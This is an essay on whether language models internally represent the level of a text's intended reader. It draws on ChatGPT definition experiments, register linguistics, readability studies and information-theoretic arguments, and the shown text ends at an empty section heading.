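# Definitions written for different readers as evidence of how language models represent discourse level

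## The question, and what "discourse level" and "representation" mean

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such programs readily explain the same thing to different readers. In April 2024, Benzon asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to define "tree" for a five-year-old (*ChatGPT defines 10 concrete terms*, 2024). It described "a tall, strong plant with a woody trunk and green leaves" that gives shade and freshens the air. When Benzon asked for a professional biologist's definition, ChatGPT described a woody perennial that undergoes "secondary growth, developing concentric rings of wood and bark over time".

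The question is what that difference shows about the inside of the model. Benzon suspected that "Level of discourse would seem to be orthogonal to subject area", meaning that how technical a text is can vary independently of what it is about, and wondered how the model organises the levels. In human writing the two can vary largely independently, since people write about trees for both toddlers and botanists. The model might have a matching internal setting for "how technical" that works the same way for trees, rain and contract law, but the pattern in human writing doesn't show that it does. It might instead have learned one way of simplifying text about trees and an unrelated way for rain, or it might be paraphrasing a children's dictionary. Telling these apart requires a rough picture of how the model works and clear definitions of "discourse level" and "representation", which people use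 loosely.

### From prompt to text

Virtually all modern language models use a design called the Transformer, and the most common variant learns by predicting the next word (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Given the prompt "Define rain for a five-year-old", the model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a long list of numbers (a vector) for each one.

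The vectors then go through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out some housekeeping, one layer does this at each position:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The feed-forward part works on one position at a time, while attention moves information between positions. Attention compares the current position's vector with those at earlier positions, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of their information to the current vector. This lets the position where the answer begins pick up both "rain" and "five-year-old". The numbers the model computes for each token at each layer are its activations. After the last layer, the program converts the final position's vector into a probability for every token in its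 vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Every new token can draw on the words "five-year-old" through attention, so the model doesn't strictly need a separate record of who the reader is. Each token it writes also becomes part of its input. ChatGPT's definition of rain for the five-year-old began "When the sky cries little drops of water". Those words are strong evidence about what kind of text this is, and they could be enough on their own to keep the rest childish.

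### Discourse level and its near relations

Discourse level here means how technical and demanding a text is for its intended reader, from an explanation for a child to one for a specialist. (Linguists also use the phrase for structure above the sentence.) Discourse level tends to correlate with reading grade, formality, technical vocabulary and amount of information, so a careless measurement can easily capture one of those instead.

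Reading grade is the easiest to pull away. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates a US school grade from the length of sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Now compare two sentences:

- A hippopotamus is an enormous animal that enjoys swimming.
- Each field is a ring.

The hippopotamus sentence scores about 12.8, the end of high school, though plenty of five-year-olds would understand it. The algebra sentence scores about −1.8, below the first year of school, but most adults would not understand it. Counting rare words would not detect this difficulty either, because the sentence has none. "Field" and "ring" are everyday words that also have technical meanings.

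Formality can also vary independently of level. "Kindly note, children, that a cat has fur" is formal but elementary. A vet who writes to a colleague that "cats are rubbish at making taurine, so skimp on it and the retinas go" is being informal at a fairly high level. Restricting vocabulary also produced different text from addressing a child. Benzon had specified child readers mainly to avoid abstract words, and later asked directly for definitions without abstract terms. ChatGPT then described a cat as a "small, furry mammal with sharp claws", whereas for the five-year-old it had written "soft, furry friend".

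The amount of information is harder to keep constant. *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) splits the complexity of science writing into plainness, meaning surface features of the language, and information content, meaning what the text conveys. Writers usually change both at once, and a simple summary drops details. One of the paper's studies tried to keep the information constant by explaining details that a simpler summary would normally cut, which made the text longer. Definitions have the same problem, because if a definition written for a child merely leaves things out, the model may have learned mostly about omission and very little about children as readers.

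Complexity may not be a single property. *Register* (Lüdeling, Szucsich and colleagues, 2024), the plan for a large research programme on how speakers adapt to situations, cites work showing that academic writing puts more into its phrases without embedding more clauses. It also mentions a study with over 300 measures of complexity. Discourse level may likewise be a set of correlated habits in the text, which is a problem for anyone looking for a single variable that represents it in a model. At a minimum, anyone who claims to have found discourse level inside a model needs to check that they haven't found sentence length or politeness instead.

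### Field, tenor and the listener

Linguists faced a version of the separability problem decades before language models. In 1964 Michael Halliday and colleagues distinguished dialect, which varies with the user of a language, from register, which varies with the use. They classified registers along three dimensions: field, mode and style. Field is what is going on. In an essay or a seminar, where practically all the activity is in language, field amounts to subject matter. Mode is the channel and the part that language plays in the situation, with speech and writing as the main division. Style is the relation between the participants, but the word had too many other meanings, and linguists later adopted Michael Gregory's replacement, tenor. *Towards a paradigmatic description of context* (Hasan, 2014) recounts the history of these dimensions.

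Asking whether a model separates level from subject is therefore close to asking whether it separates tenor from field. The match is imperfect, because tenor covers rank, intimacy and politeness as well as how much the reader knows. The 1964 scheme also listed "technical registers like biology and mathematics" under field, so technicality, the most obvious ingredient of discourse level, was originally classed with subject.

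*Text as Semantic Choice in Social Contexts*, by Halliday, analyses each clause as carrying several kinds of meaning at once. "The Grays retired to their beds" describes a process, with participants and a place (ideational meaning). It also makes a statement to somebody (interpersonal meaning) and takes the Grays as its starting point (textual meaning). These analyses bracket the same six words in different ways. Separate systems of choice can evidently affect the same words, so it is hard to infer the systems from the words. Hasan, who belonged to this school, judged that after half a century it still had no viable principles for recognising either the situational features or their linguistic correlates. Field and tenor are therefore good terms for posing the question about models, but they give only weak grounds for expecting a particular answer.

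Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, use "audience design" to mean that speakers design each utterance for specific listeners, who rely on this to interpret it. Speakers use common ground, the knowledge and beliefs they share with their listeners. Common ground comes from belonging to the same communities, from shared experiences and from the conversation so far. A model given a one-line prompt has almost nothing except community to go on. "Five-year-old" names a group, and the model has to rely on its training for what members of that group can be expected to know.

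Clark and Murphy also discuss how specific a description should be. People generally say "the dog" rather than "the animal" or "the spaniel", because a finer word would imply that the distinction mattered. But they should say "the penguin" rather than "the bird", which would suggest something that flies and sings. The right word depends on the thing described even when the speaker's policy towards the listener stays the same, which makes it harder to separate that policy from the choice of words.

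Bell (1984), in *Language style as audience design*, goes further and treats style as essentially a response to the audience. Bell argues that topic affects style only by association, so that people discuss education in roughly the style they would use to a teacher. Part of the evidence comes from Coupland's recordings of a travel agency assistant. Her rate of dropping h's shifted by 25 percent between work and other topics, and by 32 percent between clients of the highest and lowest class. Her pronunciation of t between vowels shifted by 31 and 55 percent respectively. Bell reads the smaller effect of topic as a sign that it derives from the effect of audience.

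That inference seems a bit quick. A smaller effect isn't necessarily a derived one, and in another study that Bell cites, one speaker shifted by 2 to 9 percent for the listener and by 19 to 34 percent for the topic. (Bell attributes this to ordinary differences between individuals.) The association is much harder to dispute, and it matters for language models whichever direction it runs in. Most text about eigenvalues is written for readers who already know some algebra, so a model that learns what such text sounds like learns its level along with its subject, without anyone mentioning a reader.

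### What would count as representing the reader

In machine learning, "representation" is often just another word for an internal activation. In that sense every model represents its reader, trivially. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, wants the stronger sense from the philosophy of cognitive science, in which a representation helps to explain why a system succeeds or fails. Suppose a model performs a task D on a range of inputs. For each input s, write h(s) for the activation vector at some chosen place, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, and h(D) for the whole collection of these vectors. Then h(D) represents a property Z of the inputs if three conditions hold:

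- **Information:** h(D) carries information about Z.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform D.
- **Misrepresentation:** for some input s, h(s) could at least in principle get Z wrong.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient. Here Z would be the audience, such as "child" or "specialist", and D would be writing definitions.

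The standard measure of the information that activations h carry about the reader Z is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), the amount by which seeing the activations reduces uncertainty, H, about the reader. In practice, the test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict Z from activations and then tested on new inputs. This condition is almost too easy to meet for audience. If half the prompts contain "five-year-old" and half contain "biologist", some activations will differ because the words differ, so a probe could succeed even if the model's answers didn't depend on the reader.

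To test whether the model uses information about Z, Harding proposes an intervention on h(s) that makes probes for Z less certain while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. The output should then get worse "in an expected way". One of Harding's referees illustrates this qualification with a model that has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If the intervention removes information about number, the probabilities should move towards 50–50. A switch to 99 percent "was" might be a worse answer, but it would not be evidence about number. If Z is the audience, a definition of rain should drift towards the generic adult one or waver between registers, but still define rain. If the text becomes gibberish or a definition of snow, the intervention has damaged something else.

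Misrepresentation is different from having no representation at all. A model might answer the prompt "Define rain for my five-year-old's science teacher" by saying that the sky is crying. Perhaps its activations carry "child" even though the reader is an adult. Harding's test is to correct the vector, again leaving everything else alone as far as possible, and see whether the answer improves as expected. If the definition becomes suitable for an adult, the model had misrepresented the reader.

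The hard part is "leaving everything else alone", because formality, length and vocabulary all correlate with audience in ordinary text. Harding allows that when two properties are correlated strongly enough in the training data, there may be no fact of the matter about which of them an activation represents. This could be true of level and formality.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts much of this but rejects the misrepresentation condition. A map of Toronto that is right only about the highways still works for highway driving, while a driver who lines up an accurate map backwards will consistently go the wrong way. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain success or failure. This argument may well settle what belongs in a definition of representation, but the condition still looks worth keeping as an experimental check, since prompts that invite a mistake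 about the reader are easy to write.

Another of Yetman's objections bears more directly on discourse level. In Harding's scheme, a state represents something relative to a task, but a representation ought to be useful across tasks, as a map of Toronto ought to help with any trip across the city. Suppose D is "defining animals". A model could satisfy all three conditions with a state that plays no role when it defines terms from weather or law. That state would represent the audience in Harding's sense, but whether the model has a *general* representation of level would still be an open question.

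### Three hypotheses

The possibility that assumes least about the model is **stored definitions**, meaning that it reproduces, closely or loosely, definitions for that audience from its training data. In the LessWrong discussion of *ChatGPT defines 10 concrete terms*, the commenter gwern pointed out that there is a lot of such material, including children's dictionaries, Simple English Wikipedia, textbook anthologies for particular grades and children's books with a recommended age. But gwern also quoted a real children's dictionary, which defines a cat as "a small, furry mammal with whiskers, short ears, and a long tail", and said that ChatGPT's definitions were worse and that memorising alone would have produced better ones. So close copying looks unlikely for "cat", though loose copying is harder to rule out.

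Yetman's discussion of look-up tables helps show what "loose" might mean. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, and a strict store of definitions would fail on a new word in the same way. A looser system can handle some new inputs. Yetman describes a toy English–French translator that has no entry for "kitty", files it with "kitten" because the two share pairs of letters, and returns *chaton*. Yetman argues that the files are plausibly representations already, in reply to people who see this as an alternative to representation. That seems right, and the more interesting question is then what the files are sorted by. If a model groups its remembered text by subject and audience together, loose copying starts to resemble the next hypothesis.

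The hypothesis of **topic-bound routines** is that the model adjusts level using separate learned patterns for each subject, with no common variable. To simplify a definition, it might drop the taxonomy and add the noise the animal makes if the subject is an animal, or drop condensation and add puddles if the subject is weather. Each routine generalises only within its subject. This hypothesis is worth taking seriously. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), which covers methods for finding and changing concepts inside models, lists "the same across contexts" among the field's common assumptions about representations. It reports criticism of those assumptions and adds that a feature might not have a single representation.

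The remaining hypothesis is a **shared level representation**, one internal variable for discourse level that serves many subjects. Word vectors offer a loose precedent. Millière describes how, in earlier word-embedding models, the step from "walk" to "walked" is parallel to the step from "swim" to "swam". In the simplest geometric form of a shared level representation, the step from a definition of rain written for a child to one written for a scientist would be parallel to the same step for trees. The hypothesis doesn't require this geometry, only that the same internal state play the same role across subjects.

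Mixtures are possible and may even be the most likely outcome. A shared variable could set roughly how far to simplify while topic-specific routines determine the wording, much as a speaker following one policy towards a listener says "dog" in one case and "penguin" in another. Or a model might draw largely on memory to define "cat" and hardly at all to define "escrow".

Still, the pure versions predict different results for one experiment. The experimenter uses only familiar animals to find the change in activations that turns definitions for children into definitions for specialists. The experimenter then adds that change (researchers call this steering) while the model writes definitions for children of an invented animal described in the prompt and of "escrow", the arrangement by which a third party holds money until a deal completes.

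| Hypothesis | Invented animal | Escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Stored definitions | No orderly rise in level, since there is no specialist text to retrieve | No orderly rise; perhaps stray wording about animals |
| Topic-bound routines | Becomes more technical | Stays childish |
| Shared level representation | Becomes more technical | Becomes more technical, and is still about escrow |

No published study seems to have run this experiment on definitions, and the result would need careful interpretation. If the definition of escrow stayed childish, the experimenter might have intervened at the wrong layer. If it became stiffer and longer, the intervention might have transferred formality. A mixture would probably produce partial transfer, with the definition of escrow changing somewhat and that of the invented animal changing more.

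## How well models fit definitions to their readers

In *ChatGPT defines 10 concrete terms*, Benzon began by testing how ChatGPT, which has no senses, would define things that people know by seeing and touching them. The terms were cat, rain, tulip, car, food, tree, fire, wind, hole and animal. Benzon first asked only for definitions. Because the answers contained a fair number of abstract terms, Benzon then asked for definitions suitable for a five-year-old and for an eleven-year-old. Benzon also asked how a professional biologist might define the five biological terms (cat, tulip, food, tree and animal). Each request went into a separate session, so ChatGPT could not just edit its previous answer.

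| Reader | Tulip (extract) | Animal (extract) |
|---|---|---|
| None named | "bulbous spring-flowering plant of the lily family" | "living organism that feeds on organic matter" |
| Five-year-old | "pretty flower that comes in lots of colors" | "creatures like dogs, birds, and fish" |
| Eleven-year-old | "colorful flowers that grow in gardens" | "living creatures that can move around, eat, and breathe" |
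| Professional biologist | "perennial bulbous plant of the genus Tulipa" | "multicellular, eukaryotic organism" |

The definitions for children use "us" and "we" and explain by example, with pizza, apples and cookies for food and a trip to Grandma and Grandpa's for a car. The definitions for a biologist classify each thing and also describe processes, such as how tulips reproduce.

The two sets of definitions for children are oddly similar. Benzon noticed that the terms were much the same and that the definitions for eleven-year-olds were a bit longer. Those definitions average 29 words against 19, but they are split into two sentences instead of one, so each sentence is shorter. On the Flesch–Kincaid formula, sentence length alone makes the older child's version almost two grades easier. In that version, ChatGPT also wrote that a car "goes vroom vroom". Benzon therefore counted three levels: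 generic, child and scientific.

In a later trial, Benzon named no reader and asked for definitions that used only terms about physical objects, processes and properties, still hoping to avoid abstraction. The model defined fire as "a rapid oxidation process", and its definition of wind mentioned air molecules and kinetic energy. The prompt's wording resembles a physics textbook, which was probably enough to raise the level of the definitions.

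These trials used only ten words, one model and one answer per prompt, but they show that a short description of the reader can change a definition a great deal, and that the change need not be proportional to the reader's age.

### The argument about copying

Benzon thought ChatGPT had probably learned from examples of language suited to each group of readers, and that it was unlikely to have used descriptions of children to infer what they would understand. This explanation left open what the examples were and how the model connected them with a phrase like "five-year-old".

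In the *ChatGPT defines 10 concrete terms* thread on LessWrong, one commenter replied that the training data didn't need to contain specific examples, because language models can generalise beyond it. Another commenter, gwern, disagreed and saw "nothing impressive or 'generalizing'" in the result, because there is so much writing for children online. When another commenter suggested that Benzon had imagined the model copying a specific part of its training data, gwern found such copying "entirely probable", since dictionary definitions of "cat" for children are easy to find.

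As gwern noted with some irony, ChatGPT's doing worse than a real children's dictionary could be taken as a sign of generalising. This is compatible with the training data containing plenty of suitable definitions, since the model could have been trained on them without copying any.

Benzon replied that it isn't obvious what "memorise" means. Given the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy, ChatGPT sometimes returned the whole speech and sometimes part of it followed by an explanation. Coherent phrases from the speech could bring it up, but incoherent strings of its words did not without further prompting.

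Benzon also held that the model needed labelled data, such as texts marked as children's stories. A commenter objected that developers don't label the data, and that models learn such categories because they help with prediction. Benzon explained that "labelled" only meant that children's books usually come identified as children's books. This seems right, and it makes the disagreement mostly about wording. If a web page gives a recommended age next to an extract, a model can learn the connection through ordinary next-word prediction.

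The generic definitions add something to this argument. Several of them, including those for rain, tulip and tree, follow almost word for word the Oxford dictionary entries that Google shows in its search results. The biologist's cat keeps the "short snout" and "retractile claws" of the generic cat and adds a family and an order. So the stored-definitions hypothesis does well for the adult versions of the very words on which it does badly for the children's versions. A model could be reciting at one level and composing at another, in which case there is no single answer to how it produces definitions. (A bad match with one children's dictionary doesn't rule out other sources, either. "Says 'meow'" could come from any number of picture books.)

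### Building the control by hand

A few years earlier, researchers had to engineer this kind of adjustment. August, Reinecke and Smith (2022), in *Generating Scientific Definitions with Controllable Complexity*, collected definitions of 8,263 scientific and medical terms from US government health websites and Wikipedia glossaries. They trained the language model BART to answer "What is X?", giving it ten related research abstracts as background. To control the level, they had BART write 100 candidate definitions of a term. A separate classifier, trained to tell journal abstracts from science news, then picked the candidate closest to the style they wanted.

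For "distributed computing", the definition picked as simple included the phrase "many computers running at the same time in different parts of the world", while the one picked as complex included "computing on a large scale without a single centralized data center". Across terms, the share of words outside the thousand most common in English was about 12 percentage points higher in the complex picks, which also scored 1.6 grades higher on Flesch–Kincaid. The difference in word share is partly a result of the method, because the classifier used that measure among others. In a test with 233 people and 50 terms, readers rated the complex picks as somewhat more complicated and harder to understand, but the differences were not statistically significant.

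This system chooses the level outside BART, the model that writes the definitions. BART received no instruction about the reader and only had to produce varied candidates. *Classroom AI* (2026) reports using separate models for different school grades, with longer sentences and harder vocabulary as the grade rises. A system can therefore produce definitions at several levels without any single model adjusting its level.

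The work on controllable definitions also shows that the supply of ready-made definitions is patchy. August, Reinecke and Smith looked up 1,000 of their medical terms in the Merriam-Webster dictionary and found entries for only 191. In *COMPILING*, Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2022) built a Chinese dataset so that models could learn to define words at different levels. They drew on two dictionaries, one for native speakers that covers about 69,000 words and one for foreign learners that covers about 6,400. A model that could only copy definitions written for learners would presumably run out of them quickly, even though the web holds much more than dictionaries.

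### Asking for the level in a prompt

With later models, the usual method is to ask for a definition suited to a particular reader. Heiman (2025), in *The Accuracy, Robustness, and Readability of LLM-Generated Sustainability-Related Word Definitions*, took 300 terms from the glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and had three models define each in one sentence. When no reader was specified, the models' definitions scored between 18.1 and 19.9 on Flesch–Kincaid, making them harder to read than the official definitions, which scored 16.3. Heiman then told one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, to make its definitions understandable to a ten-year-old. Their score fell from 19.9 to 16.4, which is still a college reading level.

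This looks like a failure, but much of it may be an artefact. Every prompt demanded a single sentence, and when the model tried to explain things to a ten-year-old, its average definition grew from about 40 words to 43. The formula penalises long sentences heavily. Here is the beginning of the child's version of "radiative forcing": "the amount of extra energy that the Earth's atmosphere receives from the sun". The complete sentence has 36 words, and breaking it into three equal sentences would lower its score by about nine grades without replacing a single word. (A ten-year-old might still struggle with it, since it begins with "Radiative forcing is" and never says what "radiative" means.)

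Human judgements avoid this problem. For *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) assembled 13,392 "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and had models answer them for people with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Raters acting as teachers read explanations by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, for 400 of the questions. They judged which level of education each explanation suited, without knowing which level GPT-4 had been asked for. Three people rated each explanation, and the majority view matched the intended level about half the time, compared with a third for random guessing.

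The researchers also searched the web for existing answers to 40 of the questions. They used research papers for the graduate level, pages for lay readers for high school, and Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum for elementary school. These answers matched their intended level 79 percent of the time. Most of GPT-4's explanations looked suitable for high school, so its misses tended towards the middle level.

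Readability scores showed a similar pattern. On the Flesch reading-ease scale, where higher means easier, GPT-4's explanations averaged 54, 46 and 35 for the three levels. These averages are in the right order, but scores within each level had a standard deviation of about 14 points, so the levels overlapped heavily. Two of the three other models behaved similarly. The third, a small model distilled from DeepSeek R1, hardly adjusted its explanations, averaging 34, 35 and 31.

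Two features of the design probably made GPT-4 look worse. The prompt forbade greetings and "ornamental words" because the researchers wanted to see adaptation of knowledge more than of style. This ban removed some of the easiest clues for raters. The study also tested explanations rather than definitions, which are shorter and have more conventional forms. The results still suggest that a model writing definitions can adjust its text in the right direction without making it suit the intended reader.

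Raters sometimes mistook explanations intended for high-school or graduate readers for elementary ones, and the questions behind these mistakes resembled those on "Explain Like I'm Five" more than other questions did. Joshi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 associates certain questions with a certain level and has trouble writing at a different one. Topic-bound routines would produce these errors, but so would a shared level variable set partly by the question and partly by the named reader.

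### Different facts as well as different words

In *Know Your Audience*, August and colleagues measured separately how much a language model changes plainness and information content. They counted the separate pieces of information in summaries made of sentences from ten research papers. GPT-3, which was allowed to drop any of these pieces, kept 42 percent of them in its simplest versions. A professional science writer kept 48 percent, so the loss is not unique to language models.

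In the study that tried to hold information constant, GPT-3.5 simplified one sentence at a time. Its simplest versions kept 98 percent of the information but averaged 1,005 words, compared with 483 in the originals and 259 in GPT-3's simplest versions, which dropped information. Words outside the 1,000 most common made up 55 percent of the originals, 28 percent of GPT-3's versions and 37 percent of GPT-3.5's. Very roughly, two thirds of the simplification in vocabulary remained when the content stayed the same. The comparison is imprecise because the two studies used different models and prompts, but it suggests that leaving out information explains only part of the simpler vocabulary.

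Counting retained facts also misses the facts that a simple version adds. ChatGPT's generic definition of rain mentions condensation and the water cycle, while the definition for a five-year-old mentions that rain makes everything outside wet and gives plants a drink. The two share little beyond water falling from the sky. The child's definition uses facts that matter to a child, rather than just a subset of the facts in the generic one.

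Some of the added material is false. In ChatGPT's definition for the five-year-old, a car is "a big, shiny toy". In Llama's definition of radiative forcing for a ten-year-old, the Earth receives extra energy from the sun, usually because of something like pollution. Greenhouse gases actually warm the planet by trapping outgoing heat. Errors like these make it harder to treat the child's and the specialist's definitions as two ways of saying the same thing.

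The kind of explanation can also change with the reader. Joshi and colleagues distinguished explanations of how something happens from explanations of what it is for. The share of GPT-4's explanations that covered how something happens rose from 55 percent at the elementary level to 64 percent at the graduate level, where all four models had their highest share. Benzon's tree example shows a similar tendency. The tree gives shade and fresh air in the version for a child, and it also grows rings of wood in the version for a biologist.

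An explanation can also match its readers' level in style without being informative to them. In a second study, Joshi and colleagues took GPT-4 explanations that raters had judged to match their intended level and gave them to people with the relevant education. An explanation counted as informative if it introduced a new concept and connected it to something the reader already knew. For readers with graduate degrees in physics, only 19 percent of questions had an informative graduate-level explanation.

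A rare word raises a readability score whether it replaces a plain word or introduces a new fact, so readability formulas cannot separate the two cases. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) uses such formulas to see whether a model treats a user as an expert, and acknowledges that changes in complexity may reflect both style and content. Comparing a model's activations on the two kinds of definition has the same problem, because the definitions contain different facts about rain as well as being written for different readers.

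### Behaviours that would separate the hypotheses

Testing models on familiar words and familiar readers does little to distinguish the stored-definitions, topic-bound and shared-level hypotheses, because all three predict reasonable answers. Cases where the training data contains little to copy are more informative.

**Invented words.** An experimenter can also test a model without steering it, by inventing a burrowing animal and asking for one definition for a child and another for a zoologist. If each definition suited its reader, that would be evidence against close copying, although the model could still borrow the form of a definition of "mole". *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) doesn't test audience, but its design would be useful here. It compares invented words with common words that have been given a new meaning and with words that keep their usual meaning. An audience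 test could redefine "tulip" as a kind of wrench and ask for definitions for a mechanic and a child. If the mechanic's definition is right but the child's describes a pretty flower, the model is probably falling back on remembered text when it writes for a child.

Neither test does much to show whether a model has a separate routine for each topic or a shared representation of level. A test of that would need to pair a level and a subject that did not appear together in the training data, and with ordinary models it is nearly impossible to know which pairings were missing. *LittleLearner* (2026) suggests a way round this. It divides a large collection of educational web text into elementary-school material and everything beyond, using estimates of the age at which people learn each word, along with limits on syntax, knowledge and reasoning. An experimenter could similarly train a model on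 elementary texts about animals and advanced texts about everything, but no elementary texts about weather. If the model then defined rain well for a child, it would have carried something about level from one subject to another.

**Unusual audiences.** The label "five-year-old" is associated with short words, a cheerful tone and stock examples such as marshmallows. Better tests would specify less typical readers, by asking for a definition of "tree" for a judge who never studied biology, or of "fossil" for a five-year-old who knows forty dinosaurs. A model that retrieves text by audience would tend to fall back on the nearest stereotype. In *ELI-WHY*, the intended readers were all adults, including those with only an elementary education, yet GPT-4 often added phrases such as "other kids" when writing for the elementary level. It could have been following a stereotype, or it may have interpreted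 "elementary school" as meaning a pupil.

**Fine gradations.** Text for children and text for specialists are both plentiful, but hardly anyone labels a text as written for a postdoctoral researcher rather than a senior PhD student. Retrieval should therefore produce a few distinct levels, like Benzon's three, whereas a graded internal variable could produce orderly steps between them. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, come closest to testing this on recent models. They gave each model 98 scientific questions with expert-written answers and had it write five versions of each answer, for readers from college student to senior researcher. They repeated the test with a child, teen, college student, graduate student and expert as the readers. They measured "jargon" as the percentage of words not on a list of 3,000 familiar words, and "information" as the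 number of separate facts.

The figures below are the percentage of questions for which a measure rose at every one of the four steps.

| Model | Jargon, college student to senior researcher | Jargon, child to expert | Information, college student to senior researcher | Information, child to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 18 | 32 | 51 |
| GPT-5 mini | 13 | 27 | 14 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 60 | 43 | 46 |
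| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | 46 | 80 | 33 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18 | 47 | 24 | 37 |

Panigrahi and August seem too harsh in reading these results as inconsistent and describing GPT-5.1's 51 percent for information as "close to chance level". Chance is 50 percent for a single step, but five versions in random order would rise at every step only one time in 120. By that standard, most of the figures are far above chance, and Claude's 80 percent for jargon is impressive. Information may have risen in order partly because length rose at nearly every step, and longer answers have room for more facts.

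The step from child to teen was large, and jargon rose there in at least 98 percent of cases for every model. Some models were less reliable between graduate student and expert. Jargon rose in 93 percent of cases for Claude with thinking but in only 37 percent for GPT-5.1, which usually used less jargon for experts than for graduate students.

This is roughly the pattern that clumps would produce, but there are other explanations. Jargon may reach a ceiling, and a senior researcher may not want more of it than a postdoc does. The models are also about a year old, and the differences between them suggest that newer ones may well do better. The most important limitation is that one prompt produced all five versions, so a model could make each version a bit harder than the last without placing any reader on a scale. Asking for each version in a separate session, as Benzon did with his four kinds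 of definition, would prevent this.

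## What output alone can prove about the inside

Suppose a model does well on the stricter tests. In separate sessions it defines rain for a child, a teenager, an undergraduate and a specialist, and a judge can usually tell which definition is for whom. Given some modest assumptions, this output shows that the model's activations carry information about the audience. It isn't enough to support the much stronger conclusion that the model has a shared representation of level, which it also uses when defining trees and contract law.

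### The weak conclusion

The argument for the weak conclusion has three premises:

1. The definitions depend on the audience, so a judge who sees only a definition can guess the audience better than chance.
2. The prompts differ only in the words that name the audience, and the randomness in picking tokens has nothing to do with those words.
3. The prompt affects the definition only through the activations that the model computes from it.

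Premise 3 is true of an ordinary Transformer, because the model can access the prompt only through attention to activations at the prompt's positions. It can be false of a larger system. August, Reinecke and Smith built a system in which a separate classifier chose among BART's definitions, so the chosen definition depended on the audience even though BART's activations contained no information about the audience. Someone who sees only a chatbot's answers can't rule out a hidden step like this.

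If the premises hold, the audience affects the judge's guess through a chain:

audience → prompt → activations → definition → guess

Each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. The data-processing inequality applies to any such chain, and it means that later steps can lose information about the audience but can't add any. The lecture notes by Barik and Jha (2025) include a short proof. Write Z for the audience, h for all the prompt's activations taken together, and Y for the definition. There are two ways to split the information that h and Y jointly carry about Z:

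I(Z; h, Y) = I(Z; h) + I(Z; Y | h) = I(Z; Y) + I(Z; h | Y)

Given the activations h, the definition Y adds no information about the audience Z, so I(Z; Y | h) = 0. The chain rule then gives I(Z; h) = I(Z; Y) + I(Z; h | Y). The last term can't be negative, so I(Z; h) ≥ I(Z; Y), which means the activations carry at least as much information about the audience as the definition does.

The judge's accuracy gives a minimum for that amount. Suppose the four audiences are equally likely, which makes the initial uncertainty log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the judge is right 90 percent of the time. Fano's inequality limits the uncertainty that can remain after the guess. It has two parts:

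- **Whether the guess is right:** −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.
- **Which of the other three audiences is correct if the guess is wrong:** at most 0.1 × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.16 bits.

At most 0.63 bits remain, so the activations must carry at least 2 − 0.63 = 1.37 bits about the audience.

The bound can be close to zero when judges are less accurate. In the *ELI-WHY* study, raters chose the intended education level, out of three, for about half of GPT-4's explanations. Three equally likely levels give 1.58 bits of initial uncertainty, and a 50 percent error rate could leave 1.5 bits, so the bound is less than 0.1 bits. The bound covers only information that reached the text and that the raters detected, so GPT-4's activations may well have carried far more.

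### Why the weak conclusion is cheap

The judge was unnecessary in the example with four audiences, because the prompt names the audience and so contains the full 2 bits. There are good reasons to think that the activations keep them.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that the activations of earlier language models such as BERT contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence itself. They reasoned that possible sentences are countable but activations are points in a continuous space, so two different sentences should practically never produce exactly the same activations. In principle, someone could then recover the sentence from its activations.

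Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different sentences never get the same representation. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this, under some conditions, for Transformers that write text one token at a time. For any two different prompts, they treat the distance between the activation vectors at the last token as a function of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Because this function is very smooth, it is either zero for every choice of parameters or zero only on a set of choices with zero volume. They rule out the first case by constructing parameters that give the two prompts different vectors. Random starting parameters therefore have zero probability of falling in that set, and ordinary training doesn't move them into it.

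Rounding the model's numbers coarsely can break this guarantee, but billions of comparisons on six models found no collisions. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the conditions of the proof all hold for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations at every position in the prompt. At each position, it tries possible tokens until one reproduces the observed vector.

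The theorem covers untrained models with random parameters. Such a model writes gibberish for every reader, yet its activations perfectly separate prompts that say "five-year-old" from prompts that say "biologist". They also separate prompts with a comma from prompts without one. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that looking for linguistic properties in activations may, in a sense, not be well grounded, and that researchers need a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

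The definitions add to the theorem by showing that some information about the audience affects what the model writes. An untrained model wouldn't pass that test, but a Transformer can pass it without forming any summary of the reader. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, contrast Transformers with older recurrent networks, which compressed all their input into a state of fixed size. A recurrent network would have to keep something about the reader in that state throughout the definition. A Transformer never has to compute a level, because it can attend to "five-year-old" in the prompt for every new token.

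### The same answers from different machinery

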